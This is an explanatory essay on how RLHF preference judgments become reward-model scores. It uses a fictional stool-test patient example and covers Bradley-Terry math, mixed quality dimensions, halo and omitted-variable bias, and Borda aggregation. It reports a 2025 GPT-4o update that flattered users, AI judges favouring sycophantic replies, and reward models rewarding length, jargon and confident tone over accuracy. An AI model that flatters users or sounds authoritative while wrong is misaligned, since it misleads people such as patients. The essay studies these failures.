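# Separating the quality dimensions inside a single preference judgment

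## What a preference judgment records and how it becomes a reward

A preference judgment is a recorded choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers of AI chat assistants collect thousands, sometimes millions, of these judgments and use them to train language models to give answers that people prefer. Most use some version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first use the judgments to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then train a second model, the one that users will talk to, to produce responses that score highly.

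Someone who picks the better of two answers has usually noticed more than one difference between them. One answer may be kinder and the other more accurate, and the choice doesn't record how the person weighed the two qualities. A *dimension* is a quality on which responses can differ, and the *overall preference* is the single choice or score meant to sum up all the dimensions. Separating the dimensions means measuring each one separately and checking that the measurements are distinct. Psychologists had the same problem long before language models, when they asked people to rate one another on several traits at once, and researchers on reward models can borrow much of their method.

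### One choice about a test result

A patient gets a positive result on a stool test that screens for bowel cancer and, frightened, asks a chat assistant whether this means cancer. Reply A opens with sympathy, explains that most positive results have another cause, and urges the patient to book a colonoscopy, the examination that would settle the question. But it wrongly states that the test detects cancer cells, when it detects traces of blood. Reply B is accurate but has only two flat sentences, one on what the test detects and one on how rarely a positive result means cancer, and it doesn't mention a colonoscopy.

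The replies are fictional, but the question is ordinary. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week, and lists understanding lab results as one use.

A is more empathetic, but B is more accurate. A is also more complete, since a patient who reads only B does not learn what to do next. If the judge prefers A, the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the two replies and a mark that A won. That row would be the same whether the judge cared only about the colonoscopy or only about the sympathy.

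Some collectors ask annotators for more than a choice between two responses. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators first rate each response on five scales: correctness and completeness (as one scale), coherence, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. The annotators then ranked the two responses on a six-point scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and justified the ranking in a sentence or two. The guidelines define overall helpfulness as covering the other four scales and anything else that matters, and they put it first among the grounds for the final ranking, so the ranking combines several qualities by design.

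The annotators' written justifications partly show which qualities they considered. Wang and colleagues searched the justifications by keyword and found words about correctness in 49.4% of them, coherence in 49.5%, and length or detail in 31.2%. These figures are undercounts because the search misses reasons phrased in other words. They still add up to more than 100%, so some annotators gave more than one reason for a choice.

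A standard reward model never receives those reasons. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces the graded comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training and stores the ratings separately.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, a positive number p, and that a judge picks A over B with a probability equal to A's share of the two strengths:

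P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A neural network outputs numbers that can be negative as well as positive. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, therefore writes each strength as p = exp(r), where r is an unrestricted score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives the form that reward modelling uses:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if A's score is one point higher, and 95% if it is three points higher.

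The reward model itself is typically a language model with one small extra layer, called a head, that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. Training adjusts the model so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

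If the untrained reward model gives the warm reply A a score of 1 and the curt reply B a score of 2, it assigns only a 27% probability to the judge choosing A. When the judge does choose A, the loss is 1.31. With the scores reversed, it would be 0.31. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each correction, raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so a confident mistake brings a large correction and a confident correct prediction almost none. If a hundred judges compared the same pair and seventy chose A, the loss for that pair would be smallest with A's score ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points.

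Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten to both replies' scores leaves every probability unchanged. Because judges compare replies to the same prompt, the reward model could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the training loss. A score therefore has no natural zero, and a high score doesn't guarantee a good answer. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives a similar caution about the labels: the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. In the patient's pair, reply A was preferred even though it contained an error, and the loss raises the score of the whole reply, including the error.

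One justification for reducing a judgment to one number dates from 1947, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms behaves as if maximising a single numerical utility. Among the axioms are that the person can rank any two options and that the rankings never run in a circle. Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold for RLHF data, because preferences drift, depend on framing and have several dimensions. Bradley-Terry can still predict choices tolerably well, but its score mixes tone, accuracy, length and anything else that influenced the judges.

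### From scores to behaviour

The last stage trains the language model against the reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop in plain terms: the language model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises:

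J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The second term penalizes the model according to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the version that entered this stage. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model can drift far from the kind of text the reward model was trained on and produce responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers also use reward models more simply, to score a batch of responses and keep the best for further training.

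Companies may combine several reward signals, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw it within days. The update had made several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited the flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. This is the company's own diagnosis, and no experiment isolates the effect of the clicks. The mechanism is still easy to see in the patient's case, because a thumbs-up for reply A counts the same whether the patient valued the advice or the sympathy.

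### Who makes the judgments

Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, according to Lambert. The NVIDIA dataset, for example, contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, whom two outside vendors recruited and managed. At least three people judged each pair independently. Science questions went to annotators with a relevant degree, programming questions to people with software engineering experience, and questions in other languages to fluent speakers. The dataset was meant for training reward models that others could use freely. Its guidelines told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so they would have skipped the frightened patient's question.

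By June 2026, OpenAI's network of more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 example responses to health questions, assessing whether each was accurate, clear, complete, appropriately cautious and useful. These assessments separate some of the qualities that a single choice between two responses would merge. Researchers turn the feedback into criteria for scoring new models.

Ordinary users also judge answers when an app shows them two and asks which is better. OpenAI uses these choices, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns, in small tests before it releases a model. Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, also sells preference tests to companies. Lambert reports that its annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, some eight months after those sales began. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues for training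 on users' choices because users know their own subject better than hired annotators do. But users aren't paid to be careful, and some click at random. The paper proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, tracking how often each user favours the stronger one, and keeping only the labels of those who seem attentive. The premise that users know their subject better is doubtful for patients, who know how frightened they are but may well not know what a stool test detects.

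AI models now make many of the judgments. Lambert estimates in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, an early and influential example, Anthropic had a language model choose between two responses using written principles. Other developers combine human and AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a core of careful human labels guides a much larger volume of AI labelling. AI judges also grade finished models. GPT-4.1 scores the responses in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's verdicts matched those of doctors about as well as doctors matched each other.

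Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI labels is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The rule is rough, since Lambert also warns that human preference data can be biased toward flattery and long answers. The distinction between noise and bias is still useful, and psychologists have worked it out in some detail.

### The vocabulary of measurement

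*Reliability* is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree. If a doctor gives reply A five out of five for empathy on Monday and two on Friday, the rating is unreliable. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most. They calculated it after keeping only the three grades per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs where even those three differed widely. New annotators grading unfiltered pairs would presumably agree less. The figure also measures agreement on the overall preference, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about accuracy.

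Agreement among similar judges doesn't show what they are measuring. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), a paper on psychological tests, defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible. It defines validity as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as different as possible, which is called *convergent validity*. For example, a doctor's accuracy ratings have convergent validity if they match the results of checking every claim in the replies against a medical reference. Both methods would then give reply A a lower score because of its claim about cancer cells.

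*Discriminant validity* is evidence that measures of different dimensions measure different things. Ratings of empathy and accuracy should differ on replies like A and B. If they correlate strongly across hundreds of such replies, raters may be making a single judgment under two names. Campbell and Fiske stressed that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. But the correlation may also arise because kind replies do tend to be accurate, since a better model writes better replies in every respect.

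The less welcome explanation is *halo*, in which a rater's general impression affects their ratings of separate dimensions. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. For example, a rater who is won over by reply A's sympathetic opening misses the error and gives the reply full marks for accuracy.

Campbell and Fiske treated halo as one source of *method variance*, the variation in scores that comes from how they were collected rather than from the dimension being measured. If an AI judge gives every long reply an extra point on every scale, A gains on B in empathy, accuracy and completeness just because it is longer. Method variance may also have affected the NVIDIA data. Annotators from one vendor mostly called one response plainly better, while those from the other mostly reported slight preferences or ties. Wang and colleagues suspect the vendors trained their annotators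 differently, but the second vendor also handled different prompts, which may have been easier, and the two explanations can't be separated using these data.

What counts as method also depends on the purpose of the measurement. A taste for long replies gets in the way when measuring accuracy, but it is the object of study for someone measuring how much detail patients want. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, take this further and analyse traits and methods on an equal footing. They keep Campbell and Fiske's 1959 logic but criticise its execution, because Campbell and Fiske compared raw correlations, in which measurement error obscures the real relations, and had no formal test of whether one correlation was larger than another.

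## Work out what a single label can and cannot reveal

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, so the simplest way to connect a choice to several qualities is to build that difference out of them. Write Δe for reply A's empathy minus reply B's, and Δa and Δc for the same differences in accuracy and completeness. If each dimension counts in proportion to a fixed weight, the difference in overall score is

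Δu = w_e Δe + w_a Δa + w_c Δc

and the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δu)), as before. A weighted sum is a simplification, since a real judge might reject any reply with a dangerous error, however kind. But the difficulties start even in this easy case.

### Two different pairs with the same probability

Suppose the curt reply B also included the advice about a colonoscopy, so that the patient's two replies were equally complete. Reply A is now two points warmer and one point less accurate, so the differences are (+2, −1, 0). With all three weights at 1, Δu is 2 − 1 = 1, and a judge picks A with a probability of 0.73. In a second pair, the replies are equally warm and complete, but one is a point more accurate. The differences are (0, +1, 0), so Δu is again 1, and a judge picks the more accurate reply with the same probability of 0.73.

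The favoured reply is less accurate in the first pair and more accurate in the second. More labels on these pairs wouldn't reveal this difference, because a thousand judges would only estimate the same 73% more precisely.

A binary label gives a developer at most one bit of information, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) points out, and a reward model can fit it using any feature that happens to accompany the winner. The paper gives the example of an annotator who is always shown a large red box and a small blue one, and always chooses the red. Those choices don't show whether the annotator prefers the size or the colour.

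### Why unmeasured dimensions stay unknown

Adding pairs of many different kinds helps to estimate Δu, but it doesn't show what Δu consists of. Write Δq for the list of three differences and w for the list of weights, so that Δu = w′Δq, which means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up. Now take any invertible matrix M, that is, any recipe that mixes the three dimensions into three new ones and that someone could reverse. Because M⁻¹ undoes M,

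w′Δq = (w′M⁻¹)(MΔq)

The new dimensions MΔq, with the new weights w′M⁻¹, give the same Δu for every pair. Both versions therefore predict the same labels, and no number of labels can distinguish them.

The labels don't even fix the number of dimensions. If we ignore completeness and give empathy and accuracy a weight of 1 each, then Δu = Δe + Δa. We can replace these two dimensions with "general quality" (Δe + Δa), which gets a weight of 1, and "warmth over accuracy" (Δe − Δa), which gets a weight of 0. The first pair scores 1 and 3 on the new dimensions, the second scores 1 and −1, and Δu is still 1 for both. A judge who balances empathy and accuracy would therefore produce the same data as a judge who responds only to general quality.

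Giving judges more possible answers may not be enough to separate the quality dimensions. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert say that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or the two are incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, the fourth answer becomes more likely as the differences on the separate dimensions spread further apart. They prove that the answers identify only the total utility, not the individual dimensions. With two dimensions, an analyst can recover the pair but can't tell which is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of dimensions fit equally well, because the model depends only on the sum and the spread of the differences, and a rotation can preserve both. One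 such rotation turns the patient's (+2, −1, 0) into roughly (+1.4, −1.4, +1), which makes completeness matter when it didn't before.

A label also doesn't show what the judge noticed. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate what people value from what they notice. A judge who misses reply A's error about cancer cells and a judge who sees it but doesn't mind both choose A. Carelessness causes a similar problem. Bradley-Terry fixes the amount of noise in advance. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), if a model instead lets the noise vary, pairwise choices no longer determine the scale of the scores. The choices then can't distinguish a careless judge from one who cares little about anything.

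### What changes once someone measures the dimensions

If doctors rate every reply for empathy, accuracy and completeness, the analyst can no longer invent the dimensions, and each choice probability gives an equation for the weights. The first pair's 73% gives 2w_e − w_a = 1, and the second pair's 73% gives w_a = 1, so w_e is also 1. The ratings thus make it possible to recover both weights from two pairs that looked the same from their labels alone. Finding w_c requires a third pair in which the replies differ in completeness.

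With many pairs and noisy choices, logistic regression estimates the weights by finding those that make the recorded choices most probable. This works only if the dimensions vary separately. If extra warmth always came with half as much loss of accuracy, the score differences in every pair would be a multiple of (+2, −1, 0), and the analyst would learn only the value of 2w_e − w_a. If that value were 1, then w_e and w_a could be 1 and 1, 0.5 and 0, or 2 and 3, and the data would fit equally well.

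Real qualities are seldom perfectly correlated. When they are closely correlated, the analyst can estimate their weights only imprecisely. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) derives the size of the errors, which shrink in proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons and depend on how the quality differences vary across pairs.

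Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show how quickly informative pairs become rare as two qualities become more correlated. If judges like both qualities and never make mistakes, a reply that is better on both wins whatever weights they give the qualities. Only pairs in which the qualities conflict therefore contain information about the weights. If the differences between the replies on the two qualities follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. That is half of all pairs at a correlation of 0, about 30% at 0.6, and 14% at 0.9.

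They then trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that includes scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated the preference labels themselves from a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and hid both scores from the models. The test pairs reversed the usual pattern, so that more truthful responses tended to follow instructions less well. Models trained on data where the two qualities were uncorrelated correctly predicted 64.5% of the choices in these pairs. Accuracy was 59.7% after training at a correlation of 0.6, close to the full dataset's 0.63, and 57.8% at 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so testing only on such pairs would have missed most of the decline.

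### When one dimension is missing

Doctors' time is expensive, and a developer might decide to measure accuracy alone. Suppose the true weights are 0.2 for accuracy and 1.0 for empathy, and leave completeness aside. Suppose also that the two differences have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because better models write replies that are both kinder and more accurate. Each extra point of accuracy then comes with 0.6 extra points of empathy on average. An analyst who relates Δu to accuracy alone gets

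apparent weight of accuracy = 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.8

which is four times the true weight. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. The general formula, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets out, multiplies the weight of the omitted variable by the slope that relates it to the included one. In a dataset where warm replies tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.6, the same judges would seem to dislike accuracy, at 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

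Such reversals occur in preference data. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of AI judges, compared 17 datasets and found that picking the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in one and only 27% in another. Picking the more correct response beat chance in all 17. The people or models that labelled the two datasets may have had different tastes in length. But labellers with the same taste would also produce the reversal if long responses were better in other respects in the first dataset and worse in the second.

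The calculation above is on the scale of Δu, which nobody observes. With real choices, the analyst has to fit a logistic regression, and its coefficients change when a variable is missing, even if that variable is unrelated to the others, as Mood explains in *Logistic Regression*. The part of empathy that can't be predicted from accuracy acts as extra noise and shrinks accuracy's coefficient toward zero. If both differences have a standard deviation of 1, the 0.8 becomes a little over 0.7. In other cases the shrinkage can outweigh the confounding. According to *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026), the estimate can fall below the true value even when the correlation with the omitted variable is positive.

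### When judges weigh the dimensions differently

All the judges so far have shared one set of weights. When judges weigh qualities differently, pooling their labels hides the disagreement. Two replies can each win half the time because every judge is indifferent between them, or because half the judges care only about empathy and half only about accuracy. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous either-or labels determine the average preference but not how much lasting disagreement lies behind it. Asking the same person twice reveals that disagreement, because stable views recur, unlike passing noise. Letting judges abstain reveals how often a forced choice hides the lack of a preference.

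Other small changes to the questions also help. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats preference labels as votes, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that two comparisons per judge can be enough to recover the mix of types in a population, under mild conditions. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in some models, asking for the best of three responses identifies how the utilities of different options vary together, which pairwise choices cannot do.

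Most developers have only pooled pairwise labels, and the reward model must give each response a single score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the judgments but doesn't reach the reward model, such as who the judge was or which objective the judge applied. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on data with hidden context ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others.

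Training raises a reply's score while the reply wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it while the reply wins less often. At the optimum, each reply's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the reply with more actual wins ends up with the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and actual wins to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who derived it on the assumption that choices follow the model.

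Suppose we add a third reply, C, to the patient's pair. It is colder and slightly less accurate than B, but more accurate than A. Also suppose that 55% of judges care mostly about empathy and rank the replies A, B, C, while the other 45% care mostly about accuracy and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each reply wins.

| | against A | against B | against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
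| Reply A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Reply B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Reply C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

Reply A wins each of its pairings by majority, but B has the highest Borda score, whether the scores are summed or averaged. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores put B about half a point above A and C about one point below A. The reward model therefore predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, but A actually wins 55% of those contests.

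Without C, A would come first, so adding a reply that every judge ranks below B lifts B above A. This matters in practice because language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions in a dataset may reflect how someone sampled them rather than what people like. Many developers also replace the judges' votes on each pair with the majority verdict before training. That produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins and would put A first. The same judgments can therefore produce either winner, even though nobody has decided how much empathy should count against accuracy.

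B may be the right winner, since no judge ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last. Borda count tends to favour such broadly acceptable options, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. A more serious concern is that it ignores how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the option that wins every majority vote also has more than twice the average utility of the option that Borda count puts first. They prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. Borda count and average utility do rank responses the same way if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, but judges with different weights are unlikely to meet that condition, because their disagreement about a response depends on its qualities.

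The theorem assumes unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs, and a model that can give any response any score. A real reward model scores every response with one set of parameters, which can make its rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank one response above another even when every judge prefers the other. In the patient's case, that would mean scoring C above B.

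### The conditions that make separation possible

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask what conditions are needed to learn from preference data how changing a reply would change people's choices. They borrow their framework from medical trials. The prompt and the two replies are the treatment, the judge's label is the outcome, and each judge has a potential label for every pair, including pairs the judge never saw.

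One condition, *consistency*, is that the recorded label is the judge's potential label for the pair shown. Another, *unconfoundedness*, is that the pairs judges see are unrelated to their preferences. Unconfoundedness easily fails when users write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get replies full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. An analyst of the pooled data could conclude that jargon suits everyone. Assigning prompts to judges at random removes the problem. Otherwise, the analyst needs to know who the experts are and adjust for the difference.

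A third condition, *positivity*, is that every combination of prompt and replies has some chance of appearing. No dataset of whole texts comes close to meeting it, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two conditions on the features of the texts. *Latent sufficiency* means that the listed features include everything about a text that affects its reward. A list that includes accuracy but omits empathy violates this condition if empathy also affects the reward. *Latent positivity* means that every combination of features can occur. Their example is completeness and brevity, which few replies combine because a complete answer usually needs some length. If two features are perfectly correlated, their effects cannot be separated, and even a strong correlation greatly increases the amount of data needed to separate them.

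Together these conditions are sufficient, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that they aren't strictly necessary, and that weaker ones may be enough when the data comes from several environments. In practice, the harder problem is that someone must know the features. Researchers have methods for finding them in old labels, but without further information these may pick up length or formatting instead of the real causes.

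A second experiment shows that confounding can make reward models less accurate. It used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with different kinds of prompts for each. The researchers gave the reward models the objective as an input and tested them on swapped combinations, such as helpfulness judgments on prompts meant to elicit harm. When the training data contained no such combinations, all three reward model designs predicted fewer than 55% of the choices correctly. Accuracy rose as the training data included more of these combinations.

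Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore favor better data over more sophisticated models. They recommend asking judges for their reasons and generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature. For example, a developer could correct only the sentence about cancer cells in reply A and ask judges to compare the two versions. The differences would be (0, +1, 0) by construction.

### What separate ratings leave out

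Choosing the corrected version of reply A requires no trade-off, but choosing between the original replies does, and the label records how the judge resolved it. Separate ratings of empathy and accuracy don't record that decision. If A got five for empathy and three for accuracy, while B got three for empathy and four for accuracy, we still wouldn't know which reply to send to the patient.

Market researchers can ask consumers directly how much each attribute of a product matters. This works well for products with many attributes, but critics often object that it misses the trade-offs people face when they decide, as Netzer and Srinivasan (2011) report in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*. Conjoint experiments are designed to capture those trade-offs by asking people to choose between whole profiles. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*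 (2026) tested whether language models could stand in for human participants in these experiments. The models came fairly close to human preferences for each attribute separately, but they didn't reliably reproduce how individuals combined attributes in a choice.

People may also be unable to state their trade-offs. Halpern and colleagues give this as a reason for learning from choices, since people are far better at recognising good behaviour than at defining it. A doctor may not know what weight she gives to empathy and still choose sensibly between two replies. Her choices can also reflect rules that no weighted sum would capture, such as a refusal to accept any dangerous error.

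This is a good reason to keep collecting overall preferences, but they aren't sufficient. Each label reflects the trade-off that one judge made on one pair. A developer who wants accuracy to count for more in medical answers has to know how much it counts already, which requires ratings of the same replies that the judges compared. The ratings supply the differences in the weighted sum, and the judges' choices make it possible to estimate the weights.

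## Estimate what the mixing does to a reward model

Most developers train on the choices alone, without the ratings. The reward model may then give accuracy less weight than the developer, or even the judges, would want. It may also learn to reward length, confidence or some other surface feature because that feature tends to accompany good answers. And a model that has become kinder but less accurate may look like an improvement because its overall score went up. The evidence on these three effects is uneven, and only one of the studies below measures trained reward models directly. The others examine the people who supply the labels, or language models trained or prompted in another way.

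### Accuracy gets too little weight

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early study of whether a single quality score reflects the errors in a response. The study used outputs from four language models on three tasks: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each output contained each of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, inconsistency with the request, self-contradiction, irrelevance, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group, who had not seen the list, rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 according to how happy they would be to receive them.

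The researchers then predicted the overall scores from the error marks with a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Each weight estimates how far the score falls when that error is present. Refusals lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. Four error types got zero weight, but they were also the rarest, so the regression had little data on them.

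A low weight for factual errors could mean that people don't mind them or that they don't notice them. A second experiment suggests that they don't notice them. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Two other instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before, and the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

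| Hidden instruction | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers' estimates are rough because they come from 300 outputs split across five conditions, and the researchers concede that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between the two groups is very wide, even though these crowdworkers were told to look facts up. The people who gave overall scores weren't told to do this and presumably missed at least as much.

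The error marks were also imperfect. As an attention check, the researchers included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. These should fail on relevance, but their facts should be no worse than those in the model's other responses. Annotators still marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, which looks like a halo effect. Annotators also agreed less about factual errors than about any other error type (0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals). Such noise pulls a regression weight toward zero, so some of the apparent neglect of accuracy may come from the difficulty of measuring it.

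The weights also depend on what annotators have just been asked to think about. When annotators marked the errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed almost every error type more closely.

Hosking and colleagues studied only annotation and did not train a reward model, but their result probably extends to reward models, which learn to reproduce their labels. If the labels barely penalise false statements, nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss will make the penalty larger.

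Judges seem to give accuracy different weight in different datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to assess how far each response agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, in about 42,000 examples from three human preference datasets. The preferred response was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Much of this is harmless, because a response should agree with a user who is right.

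Cases in which the user was wrong are more informative. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 14.2 points for valid factual claims. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The datasets differ in their annotators, prompts and instructions, so it isn't yet clear which of these matters most. The study audits labels and doesn't train models on them, but it weakens the common claim that human feedback in general teaches models to flatter.

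### A surface feature stands in for quality

In Hosking and colleagues' data, ratings of assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. They found that Llama 2 13B, an RLHF-trained model, wrote more assertively than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too. We would expect this result if a reward model had learned to score answers higher for sounding confident.

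*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for this kind of substitution using five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (here, excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Isolating each feature required pairs that differed in that feature and as little else as possible.

They had GPT-4o write a response, rewrite it to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared only the two rewrites, so any general polish GPT-4o adds when rewriting should be present in both. For the patient, GPT-4o might rewrite the colonoscopy advice in clinical vocabulary and then back into plain words. The researchers made 100 such pairs for each feature and took the majority verdict of three people on each pair. They compared these verdicts with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public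 preference dataset, and of three commercial language models acting as judges.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose them about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. Reward models and people also chose the sycophantic version about equally often, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of those pairs, so they must often have chosen it in different conversations. A developer who compared only the two averages would have missed this disagreement. The commercial judges chose the sycophantic version 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

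Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of that conflict comes from noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two-thirds for a two-to-one vote. The length pairs averaged 0.72, which means only about one pair in six had a unanimous vote. Even a perfect model would often disagree with such narrow majorities. Annotators agreed more on vagueness, where more than half the votes were unanimous, but those three annotators were the researchers themselves, because the questions required knowledge of their field.

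To see where the reward models' preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response was a list, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. These imbalances are modest, but on the controlled pairs, the five features correlated on average +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Omitted-variable bias could produce this result, for instance if jargon often accompanies expertise. Some of these preferences may also come from the language models that the reward models were built from.

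The researchers showed that retraining with different labels can change those preferences. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing response, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they mixed in some ordinary examples. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the second column.

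| Feature | Change in how often the reward models choose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The reward models chose responses with each feature less often, but their choices moved clearly closer to people's only for vagueness and jargon. The method can only train a reward model to penalize a feature, which doesn't help with lists, where the models already matched people fairly well. The new pairs also don't isolate the feature, because the losing response had already lost before GPT-4o added the jargon. The single-feature comparisons that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend would give a cleaner signal but would require new labels.

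The retrained models' average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed, which is good news for anyone who wants to use the method. But a developer who relied on RewardBench alone would not have noticed the fault or that retraining had fixed it.

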